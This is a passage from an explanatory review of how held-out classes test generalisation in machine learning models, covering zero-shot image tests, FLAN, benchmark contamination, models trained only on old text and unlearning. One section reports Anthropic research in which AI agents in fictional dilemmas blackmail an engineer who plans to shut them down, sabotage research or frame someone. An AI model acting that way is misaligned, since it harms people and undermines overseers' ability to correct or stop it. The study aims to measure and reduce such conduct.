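The team's theory explains why the transfer runs mostly one way. Let ε be the model's average error on single steps, weighted by how often each situation occurs in single-step practice. The chance of failing a sequence is at most C × ε, where C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of the average number of times a situation arises in a sequence to its share of the practice problems. If the practice problems match the sequences perfectly, C equals the number of steps, so an error of 2% over 20 steps gives a bound of 40% on the chance of failure. If one situation is half as common in practice as in the sequences, C doubles and the bound rises to 80%. If practice never covers a situation that arises in the sequences, the theory gives no guarantee, even for a model that is perfect on single steps. In the other direction, a model that completes whole sequences must usually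 get the first step right, so success on sequences limits its error on single steps.

This fits OMEGA's compositional failures, since its model practised skills only separately. It also fits *Composition-RL* (2026), which joined existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. Models trained on joined pairs did much better on chains of three than models trained on the original problems, with accuracy rising from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. However, those chains mostly lengthen a familiar kind of composition. In He's study, training on sequences helped only modestly when tasks needed a skill missing from training, such as working in several dimensions.

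A model's ability to combine skills can be uneven even within one kind of puzzle. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar shapes. It learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) before deeply nested ones, and had lasting trouble with right-nested ones such as 3 + (5 × (9 − 2)). On *COGITAO*, a benchmark that builds grid puzzles from 28 transformations, several architectures chosen for their suitability to composition did well on familiar tasks but consistently failed on new combinations of the same transformations.

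### From puzzles to mathematics

In a more distant kind of transfer, practice in one subject would help in another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says the extent of such transfer is actively debated, and some of the disagreement comes from what the scores measure. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to produce counterexamples to mathematical statements improved from 13% to 65% on a standard set of competition problems, without training on any of them. But its initial score was low largely because it did not write its answers in the form the scoring program expected. On school word problems, where the original model already used the right form, accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, and this smaller gain is better evidence of transfer.

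Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, kept mathematics out of the later training stages. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions to four kinds of grid puzzle, then applied reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. They tested it on 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The model solved 16% of the problems at least once before this training, 23% after imitation and 29% after reinforcement learning.

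The team then sorted the model's reasoning into steps such as computing, checking, trying out a hypothesis and backtracking. Reinforcement learning had lengthened the runs of computing and checking, but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. This is consistent with OMEGA's matrix-rank result, in which practice made the model worse at a problem with a shortcut. To reverse these cuts, the team gave extra reward to correct solutions whose reasoning the model would have been unlikely to produce before reinforcement learning. This restored much of the lost behaviour and raised the score to 36%, but the two gains are less closely linked than they appear. On the 16 problems that only this version solved, just 3 of its 24 successful attempts contained a hypothesis followed by backtracking.

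The gain is also much smaller with a single attempt per problem, where accuracy went from 1.5% to 3.2%. Picking out a correct solution from 32 attempts requires a way to check them. The model had also learned mathematics in pretraining. The puzzles probably improved how it searched through knowledge it already had, so this does not test a model that lacks mathematics.

Maniparambil's team also ran its model on 100 of OMEGA's transformative problems, again with 32 attempts each, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 31% before the puzzle training, 43% after imitation, 42% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 45% with the extra reward. These figures aren't comparable with the near-zero scores of 2025, which came from a different model and a different scoring rule. Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions. This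 fits OMEGA's suggestion that models may need to see varied ways of solving problems before reinforcement learning if they are to learn new strategies. Thirty-four of the problems went unsolved by every version of the model, and most of these were about powers of complex numbers and the intersections of unusual functions.

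## Held-out task categories and pretrained models

Most of the chemistry, materials and protein models discussed so far were trained from scratch, so deleting a class from the data meant the model never saw it. Many developers now start from a pretrained model, as the researchers who experimented with mathematics problems did, and withhold the class only from further training. If the pretraining data included the class, the test score measures performance on a class the model was already trained on. Image recognition researchers ran into this problem several years before it became pressing for language models.

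### Recognising animals from descriptions

In zero-shot learning, researchers leave whole classes of objects out of the training photographs and give the model a description of each missing class. One standard dataset, Animals with Attributes, describes each of 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes, such as colours and stripes. Forty kinds are for training and the other ten are for testing.

Many methods learn a score for how well a photograph fits a description:

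score = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

Here θ(x) is a list of numbers describing photograph x, φ(y) is the list of attributes of class y, and W is a grid of weights that training adjusts. The model picks the class with the highest score. It can score a class it has never trained on because W applies to any list of attributes. Describing a chemical element by its size and charge, instead of by an indicator of which element it is, uses the same idea.

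The numbers in θ(x) usually come from a pretrained network. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, used ResNet-101, which had learned to recognise 1,000 classes of object from labelled ImageNet photographs. They found that those classes included some of the "unseen" test classes in four standard datasets: 6 of 10 in a collection of animals (including the giant panda, the leopard and the hippopotamus), 7 of 12 in a small collection of everyday objects, 6 of 72 in a collection of scenes, and 1 of 50 in a collection of birds.

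The team made new splits in which no test class was among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then reran 13 methods. On the original animal dataset, all 13 lost between 9 and 28 percentage points of accuracy. On birds and scenes, where the overlap with ImageNet had been small, most scores changed little. The ranking of the methods also changed. A method called SAE had the highest accuracy on the animals under the old split, at 80.6%, but it scored 53.0% under the new one, behind several other methods.

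The new splits test on different classes, which may be harder or easier, so the drop does not cleanly measure leakage. On the everyday objects, several methods scored higher on the new split despite the large overlap in the old one. The old test sets give better evidence of leakage, because every method did better on their overlapping classes than on the others.

Other researchers soon accepted the correction. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports 85.8% accuracy on the old animal split but calls such results inconclusive as tests of zero-shot learning. It also confirms that scores fall on the new splits. *Progressive Ensemble Networks for Zero-Shot Recognition* (2018) uses the new splits too.

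### When familiar classes are allowed as answers

A second weakness of these tests was that the model chose only among the unseen classes. For the animals, it had ten possible answers, with the 40 training classes excluded. People using an image classifier can't rule out the familiar classes in advance. In generalised zero-shot learning, the model may answer with any class, seen or unseen.

Suppose a model trained on horses but not on zebras gives a photograph of a zebra these scores: horse 2.0, zebra 1.7, seal 0.1. It answers correctly if only zebra and seal are allowed, but wrongly if horse is allowed too. Training has repeatedly raised the "horse" score on horse-shaped animals, but never the "zebra" score.

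Xian and colleagues measured both versions on their new splits. The table gives the accuracy of four methods on the original animal dataset.

| Method | Unseen classes, old split | Unseen classes, new split | Unseen classes, new split, any answer allowed | Seen classes, any answer allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 78.6% | 59.9% | 16.8% | 76.1% |
| SJE | 76.7% | 65.6% | 11.3% | 74.6% |
| SAE | 80.6% | 53.0% | 1.8% | 77.1% |
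| DAP | 57.1% | 44.1% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

ALE's 16.8% accuracy on unseen animals was the highest of any method when the methods could choose from both familiar and unseen classes. The team reported the harmonic mean of the accuracies on familiar and unseen classes, which is twice their product divided by their sum, so that a high score on familiar classes would not hide a low score on unseen ones. ALE's harmonic mean is 27.5%, while its ordinary average is 46.5%.

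Adding a step that first checks whether a photograph shows something unfamiliar raised one method's accuracy on unseen animals from 0.9% to 8.4%. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this suggests that the low accuracy came partly from a bias toward familiar answers.

A model that predicts reaction products is always tested on the generalised version of the problem, because it can output any molecule. With the Grignard esters withheld from training, Bradshaw and colleagues' model could still predict the familiar single addition, and it nearly always got the double additions wrong. It would have scored much higher on a multiple-choice test limited to products of the withheld class.

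### Withholding types of task from a language model

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) applied class holdouts to language models in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They made their model, FLAN, by instruction tuning a 137-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 2.5 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as plain requests, such as "Please translate this sentence to French".

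The team sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. To test FLAN on translation, they tuned a copy only on the other clusters. Google Research's *Introducing FLAN* explains that withholding a single dataset would not be enough, because practice on one question-answering dataset might help with another. When the team withheld natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they also left out the closely related datasets on recognising paraphrases.

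FLAN did better than the untuned model on 21 of 25 tasks when neither had examples in the prompt. But the untuned model often did much better with a few worked examples in the prompt, and this comparison matters more for a class holdout. The table shows four tasks. The prompts contained ten examples for the trivia questions and five for each of the other three tasks.

| Task | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, with examples | FLAN, cluster withheld, no examples |
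|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU score) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions (% correct) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Judging film reviews (% correct) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Inference, ANLI round 1 (% correct) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

(BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.)

Five sentences are too few to teach a model French, so the untuned model must already have been able to translate, and the examples made clear what the prompt was asking for. Instruction tuning on other tasks apparently made this clear too, which is why the last two columns nearly agree in the first three rows. On the inference task, examples did not help the untuned model, but tuning on other types of task added 8 points. The resulting 47.7% is still a poor score, since guessing gives 33%.

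Other results from Wei and colleagues also suggest that tuning mostly made existing abilities easier to call on:

- Instructions mattered. Across four withheld clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2. A copy tuned on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions averaged 37.3.
- Tuning gave little or nothing when the task was to finish an incomplete sentence or paragraph, which is what pretraining had practised. On seven commonsense and pronoun tasks of this kind, FLAN beat the untuned model on only three.
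- Size mattered. Tuning helped models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on withheld clusters and hurt models of 8 billion or fewer. The team's possible explanation is that the tuning tasks used up a small model's capacity.

With three task clusters withheld, scores on them also generally rose as the team tuned on more of the other seven, with no sign of levelling off. This is what Baxter's theorem about the number of tasks would lead us to expect, though adding clusters also added datasets.

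The study has something close to a seen-class baseline. The team took the copy of FLAN with the relevant cluster withheld and used the withheld task's full training set to adjust a short list of numbers placed before each input, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. With this tuning, accuracy was 91.7% on RTE, an inference dataset, against 78.3% without it, and 86.3% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, against 80.2%. These gaps of about 13 and 6 points are much smaller than the 75-point gap for Grignard esters in a model trained from scratch, but pretraining probably closed much of the gap before the experiment began.

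FLAN is therefore good evidence that instruction tuning carries over to types of task left out of the tuning. It can't show how a model would do on a type of task missing from all its training, because the web text used in pretraining is full of translations, quizzes and film reviews. Testing that would require a second model, pretrained without such text.

### Looking for copies

A model's pretraining text may also include the test questions. Wei and colleagues searched FLAN's pretraining text for runs of about 13 words that also occurred in test examples. For DROP, a set of questions about passages, only 61 of 9,536 examples had no overlap. Nearly all of the overlap was in the passages, which came from public web pages, rather than in the questions. Across datasets, scores on examples without overlap were not consistently lower than scores on the whole set, so overlap probably did not inflate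 the results much.

This check finds copies of test examples. It would not detect a million other French sentences printed beside their English translations, so passing it doesn't show that the pretraining data lacked the class.

Pretraining and test data can share strings just as often in chemistry. *SynCat* (Nguyen, To and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than MAELLE, studied models that sort reactions into types. One competitor, RXNFP, had been pretrained on 2.8 million reactions. The team counted how many test reactions appeared among them, written identically.

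| Test set | Share found in RXNFP's pretraining data |
|---|---|
| USPTO_TPL, original reactions | 99.97% |
| USPTO_TPL, balanced reactions | 14.70% |
| Schneider, original reactions | 72.58% |
| Schneider, balanced reactions | 6.23% |
| USPTO-50k, original reactions | 12.95% |
| USPTO-50k, balanced reactions | 0.32% |
| SynTemp, three versions | 0.39–0.44% |

The balanced version of each dataset has exactly as many reactions as the original, so it probably contains the same reactions with missing molecules added, which changes their strings. If so, the figures in those rows are low because the strings differ, and RXNFP's pretraining covered nearly all of the chemistry in the balanced USPTO_TPL set too. Counting exact matches gives a minimum estimate of leakage.

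RXNFP's accuracy follows the overlap to some extent. With a small neural network on top, it averaged 98.9% on the original reactions and 91.7% on SynTemp. A method using fixed fingerprints, which need no pretraining, scored 95.1% and 96.6%, so SynTemp is not simply harder. But SynTemp's classes are reaction templates rather than named types, which may suit RXNFP less for reasons unrelated to copying.

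### Recall behind apparent learning

When a company doesn't publish its pretraining data, outsiders can test whether a model recalls benchmark problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. In one case, given only the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ be a perfect nth power, and then the right answer, 7.

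Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another company, completed 3.8% of the problems and answered 2.4%. On a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2%. Similarly, Qwen completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition and none from 2025.

These findings bear on a puzzle from reinforcement learning. Several groups had improved Qwen's score on MATH-500 with rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right, such as a coin toss. The same training did little for Llama, or made it worse. Wu and colleagues considered whether training was bringing out answers Qwen had memorised, or whether Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped it.

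To separate them, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions at random, so that no copy could exist in the pretraining data. On problems of 5 and 10 steps, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded as the problems got longer, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

The team also worked out how random rewards could favour memorised text. The training method limits how far one update can move the probability of each token. On net, random rewards push a token's probability back up if it has fallen by more than 20% and back down if it has risen by more than 20%. A token that starts at 0.85 only gets the upward push, because a 20% rise would take it above 1, while a token that starts at 0.5 gets no consistent push. Memorised answers consist mostly of high-probability tokens, so random rewards strengthen them.

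The experiment alone does not settle the matter, because the generated problems are not only new but also pure calculation with long decimal answers, and the team had to give partial credit for close answers. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to the chat format, which had lowered its starting score. Still, the recall test result is hard to explain unless the pretraining data contained copies of the MATH-500 problems, which makes MATH-500 a poor test of what reinforcement learning teaches this model. Generated problems such as OMEGA's avoid such copies, but they do not rule out pretraining on the same subject.

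### Training a model's conduct on different cases

The same questions come up when developers train a model to behave well and want to know whether it will do so in situations they did not think of. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested models on fictional dilemmas that tempt an AI agent to do something wrong. In one kind, the agent learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it could blackmail the engineer. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

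Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation, lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

The team then built a different training set, in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should think and act. The assistant has no decision of its own to make and takes no actions. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The quality of the answers was essential, as the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a last step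 in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

The gap between the two training sets was larger on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the two methods equally good. Anthropic saw something similar in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

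The scenarios are unlikely to have leaked into the pretraining data, because the experimental models finished pretraining before Anthropic published them. Pretraining probably mattered in another way. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction in which they behave badly. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none written to match the tests, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

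The advice set is not a fully independent class, however. The team compared many versions of its training data by their scores on the dilemmas, so by Baygin and colleagues' definition those dilemmas were development data. The prompts that generated the advice also described the kind of misconduct that worried the team. The audit is therefore better evidence of transfer, but it too covers a limited list of misconduct, and the experiments mainly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

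### Checking that a class was withheld

The steps below are for checking whether a class removed from the last stage of training appeared in an earlier stage.

1. List everything that shaped the model, including the pretraining data, any network that supplied its inputs, and the examples used to choose its settings.
2. Search each of these for the class as well as for the test examples. Put the records into a standard form first, and look for near-copies and for the class under other names.
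3. If the pretraining data are secret, give the model the first part of each test example and see whether it can supply the rest. Do the same with examples written after its pretraining ended, and with a model from another developer.
4. Test the pretrained model before the last stage of training, both without examples and with a few in the prompt. A large jump from a handful of examples means that it had probably learned the class already.
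5. Write or generate new test examples, so that no copies can exist. This removes memorised answers but not general knowledge of the class.
6. Let the model give answers from familiar classes as well as from the withheld one.
7. If the result matters enough, pretrain a smaller model with the class removed from all its data and a second one with the class left in. Training models only on texts written before a discovery is a version of this step.

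If step 7 is too expensive and the search in step 2 is impossible, researchers can accurately say only that the class was missing from the last stage of training.

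## Withholding an era or a known discovery

Removing everything written after a certain date is easier than finding every mention of a class in trillions of words of pretraining text. If a language model trains only on text from before a discovery, that text cannot describe the discovery under any name. This is a time split like the ones Bradshaw and colleagues ran on patents, but applied to all of the model's training text.

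### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, the test is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that managed this would be artificial general intelligence. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he had asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, and thought the systems of the time were far from it. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested something similar in a 2025 essay called *The Einstein AI model*.

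A more detailed protocol, the Einstein test, specifies some details that Hassabis left open. Developers submit their system before a committee of experts chooses the discovery, so nobody can tune the system to it. The committee supplies the knowledge available before the discovery. The system can request experiments, and the experts provide the results of any that were feasible at the time. An answer passes if it is formally equivalent to the historical theory or better than it.

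General relativity suits this kind of marking because it makes numerical predictions. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and astronomers in 1911 could explain all of the turning except about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century. General relativity predicts an extra turn of 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians per orbit, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse, and e measures how stretched it is. For Mercury this is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits it completes in a century. A model that derived this formula from its own principles would have done much more than imitate old physics prose.

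The cutoff year determines how much of the discovery is missing from the training data. In 1907, Einstein argued that a uniform gravitational field has the same effects as steady acceleration, and he later built general relativity on this idea. Training data up to 1911 would include that paper, but a 1900 cutoff would exclude it, along with special relativity and light quanta.

### A model of the nineteenth century

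Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. 张 (2026) describes the outcome in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a *Nature* feature by the science writer Philip Ball.

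Hla gave the model descriptions of puzzling observations, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, whereas higher-frequency light does. In 1905 Einstein explained this by proposing that light comes in packets whose energy is proportional to their frequency. Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses. Most of its answers failed. They sounded like physics, but the model was mainly imitating the phrasing of historical texts and did not relate the observations to one another.

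The answer about pulses is less impressive than it first looks because it omits the link between energy and frequency, which explains the experiment. A model could also arrive at "separate pulses" by repeating an idea that physicists had dropped, since Newton had argued that light is a stream of particles and many nineteenth-century books discuss that theory.

### Talkie

Talkie, the largest of these models when it appeared, has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American copyright had expired on works published through 1930.

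The team also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on present-day web pages, using the same amount of computation. The twin did better on average on standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. Removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 cut the gap between the models roughly in half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

The announcement lists later inventions that a model like this might be asked to anticipate, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but reports no attempt at any of them. The experiment closest to a class holdout tested whether models trained on the old text could write computer programs, which did not exist in 1930. The team put a few Python programs in the prompt and asked the models to write others, with 100 attempts per problem. These models did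 far worse than models trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

In one case the prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "hat" becomes "mfy". The task was to write the decoder. Talkie copied the line and changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which produced a correct decoder. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but few one-character changes to that line give a working program, and a model with 100 attempts could find the right one without understanding inverses.

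Another experiment measured how improbable the model found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*, in bits per byte, where a byte is about one character. The model gives a 100-character sentence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ at 1 bit per byte and 2⁻¹²⁰, about a million times smaller, at 1.2 bits per byte. The descriptions became more improbable for events after 1930, most noticeably those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The team sees this as an early step toward measuring how well models forecast. Unfamiliar vocabulary also raises the measure, so a sentence about television would count as surprising even if the event in it were predictable.

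### How later facts get into old text

A scanned document can contain text written after its recorded date. Levine and colleagues say later text can leak into a collection through wrong dates in library records, or through later introductions and footnotes in old books. They filtered their collection with a program that flags documents containing runs of words typical of later periods, but the program missed some. When asked about 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed New Deal laws. It also gave details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to 张, it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

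Modern facts can also enter the training text during scanning, because the most accurate software for turning page images into text uses modern AI models, which sometimes insert them. The team therefore used older software that makes more mistakes. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on the older software's raw output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

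Modern influence can enter by a third route, the training that teaches a text predictor to answer questions. Levine's team took its first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate Talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The team accepts that this training shapes the model anachronistically, and after it a smaller version of Talkie wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, likewise notes that only the base model was trained entirely on old text. The base model is therefore safer for testing discovery, though it is harder to question.

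*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure leakage by asking a model about 2,344 events dated between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff counts as knowledge, and a correct answer about a later one counts as leakage. A modern AI model selected the events and marked the answers, so the test leans towards events that are well known today. The test is also better at proving leakage than at ruling it out, because a single footnote on curved space in the training data could spoil a test on general relativity even if the data never mentions the Second World War.

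*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a modern model to pretend it is in an earlier year, such as 1911, does not reliably remove later knowledge, particularly when the question is related to that knowledge only through cause and effect.

### Failure by a weak model

Models trained on old text are weak partly because there is so little of it. The pretraining collection for FLAN, a 2021 model, was almost ten times the size of Talkie's. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far less capable than those of 2026.

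*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, shows how far behind Talkie is. The scores below are for answers the models wrote themselves.

| Model | Knowledge | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 20.3 | 54.4 |
| Talkie, conversational | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 50.2 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.2 | 76.7 |
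| Kimi K3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |

Talkie's conversational version matches the intended period much better than the two Qwen models, but it scores lower on knowledge than even a modern model about half its size. When *Chronologic* instead measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers, Talkie's base version led in every category. The scoring method therefore matters a good deal, but a discovery test has to use answers that the model writes, and Talkie is weakest on those.

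A seen-class baseline would help to interpret a failure. Suppose Levine's team trained a second Talkie with Einstein's 1915 papers and a shelf of relativity textbooks added back, and this copy could not work out Mercury's orbit either. The original's failure to invent the theory would then be no evidence about its ability to invent, because a model of that size could not use the theory even after training on it. The modern twin comes close to this baseline, since its training text surely mentions relativity, but the rest of that text also differs from Talkie's. A useful first step, needing no new training, would be to test the old-text models on examination problems from their own era, since a model that cannot do 1890s mechanics is unlikely to find the physics of 1915.

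### Deleting one result from a trained model

A modern model is strong enough to attempt a derivation, but its training text contains the answer. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes removing the answer afterwards. Unlearning is further training that tries to take particular information out of a finished model, and developers normally use it for privacy, copyright or safety. Yang would use it as an experiment:

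1. Choose a result with a checkable form, such as a theorem.
2. List its "forget-closure", which contains every statement and proof of the result, paraphrases, equivalent formulations, the intermediate results that lead to it, and longer chains of reasoning that end there.
3. Train the model to lose all of this, for example by adjusting its weights so that those texts become less probable.
4. Look for remains. Ask indirect questions, examine the numbers inside the network, and see whether a little extra training brings the knowledge back.
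5. Give the model axioms and tools from outside the closure and ask for the result. A proof checker such as Lean, or a hidden set of tests for a program, decides whether the answer is right.

Yang would also run unrelated tests, to confirm that the unlearning has not damaged the model in general.

One of the two suggested pilots uses a mid-level theorem, and the other uses the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a string of letters in a longer text. Suppose a program is looking for ABABC and has matched ABAB when the next letter is A. A naive search moves one place along and starts again. Knuth–Morris–Pratt uses the fact that the last two letters matched, AB, are also the first two letters of the pattern, so it continues from the pattern's third letter without going back over the text. Yang's paper is a position paper and leaves both pilots to later work.

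Step 2 is the weakest part of the proposal. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a closure that contained everything implying the theorem would contain the axioms, and the model would have nothing to start from. Yang therefore has to stop the closure somewhere and call what remains "permitted". If it stops too early, the remaining lemmas make the proof easy, and if it stops too late, the task may be too hard for anyone. Deciding when a reaction class counts as new involves the same difficulty, but here the choice is about what to leave in the model.

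General relativity would be a particularly bad discovery to withhold. A modern model's training data also includes descriptions of satellite navigation, whose clocks need a correction of about 38 microseconds a day for the effects of motion and gravity, and a century of mathematics and astronomy that grew out of the theory. Any of this material would give the model clues that Einstein didn't have, but removing it all would take out much of modern physics.

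Yang's claim that even small pilots could settle the question either way seems too hopeful. Yang cites work showing that models often reconstruct deleted facts by another route, and that a little extra training can restore them, so a model that succeeds may be recalling the result in a way the checks missed. A model that fails may have been damaged by the unlearning. Training a second copy to forget an unrelated result of similar size, then asking it for the original result, would help show whether unlearning caused the failure, but not whether a success was recall.

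In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the field's own terms and ask the model for the underlying solution. This takes much less compute than retraining or unlearning. But the model keeps everything it learned in pretraining, so a good one may recognise a familiar problem in unfamiliar words.

### Hindsight in the prompt

Whoever writes the prompt for a rediscovery test knows the discovery. Hla's prompts included the thought experiment about a lift, in which a person in a closed, accelerating box feels just what gravity would make them feel. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, helps to explain why this matters. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates three kinds of reasoning:

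- Deduction works out the consequences of a rule.
- Induction infers a rule from many cases.
- Abduction proposes a new explanation.

Zahavy argues that induction can't account for general relativity because few observations pointed to it. The hard part was the abductive "jump" to the theory's starting assumptions. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but can't make the jump.

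On this account, a prompt that includes the lift already supplies most of the jump, so success would mainly show deduction. Zahavy's claim that models are structurally incapable of the rest is much less secure. It rests on one historical case, and the failures of Hla's model add little support because the model is so small. An AI system's refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026 doesn't settle the claim either, since the conjecture had already been stated.

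Choosing which observations to include in the prompt also gives away information. Philipp Lenard found in 1902 that brighter light does not give each electron more energy, so a model whose training data ends with the nineteenth century can only get this finding from the prompt, and singling it out reveals what needs explaining. Physicists of the time had to judge for themselves which results mattered. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann's measurements of fast electrons seemed to contradict special relativity, but Einstein kept the theory, and later experiments supported it. A fairer prompt would include Kaufmann's result and many other anomalies, including some that led to no discovery, and leave the model to decide which were worth pursuing. Under the Einstein test's protocol, guidance should avoid steering the system, but someone who knows the answer still has to write it.

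Hindsight also affects the marking. If one answer in 200 happened to sound like quantum theory to a modern physicist, someone who collected 1,000 answers would have about five to quote. To show that the photoelectric prompt caused the resemblance, a researcher would have to ask the model the same questions without describing the experiments, mix the two sets of answers, and have physicists mark them without knowing which set each came from.

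When data are plentiful, researchers can directly test whether a model that gives good answers has learned a theory. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. 张 reports that the model learned something from these systems but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each one. Neither scarce text nor a badly chosen prompt caused this failure. However, the result concerns one specialised model, and a system that writes out and tests equations might do better.

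### One discovery, one verdict

Even a perfect version of the 1911 test would be a single trial. After one failure, a system's true success rate on such discoveries could still be as high as 95% at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty failures on twenty discoveries would rule out any rate above about 14%. A success is easier to overrate, because general relativity is famous and developers who know the target can keep adjusting their model until it produces the theory. General relativity would then be development data in Baygin and colleagues' sense. These are good reasons for the committee to choose the discovery late and keep it secret, and for the test to cover dozens of discoveries, most of them obscure.

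General relativity was also not the only reasonable answer. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a simpler theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity and, in its final form, with the idea behind Einstein's lift thought experiment. Its main conflict with the evidence of the time was its prediction that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly in the wrong direction, and some physicists were willing to look for another cause for that discrepancy. The evidence went clearly against the theory only in 1919, when astronomers measured starlight bending near the Sun. A machine that proposed Nordström's theory from the evidence of 1911 would fail the test as Hassabis framed it, even though it would have done original physics.

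## From held-out scores to real discoveries

Chen and Jung's near-zero scores on unfamiliar reactions and the 55.7% that Su's team reported for the Chan–Lam coupling both bear on whether models can discover things. Getting from such a score to a claim about discovery takes an argument, and the usual one has three premises:

- A class withheld from training stands in for a class that nobody has discovered.
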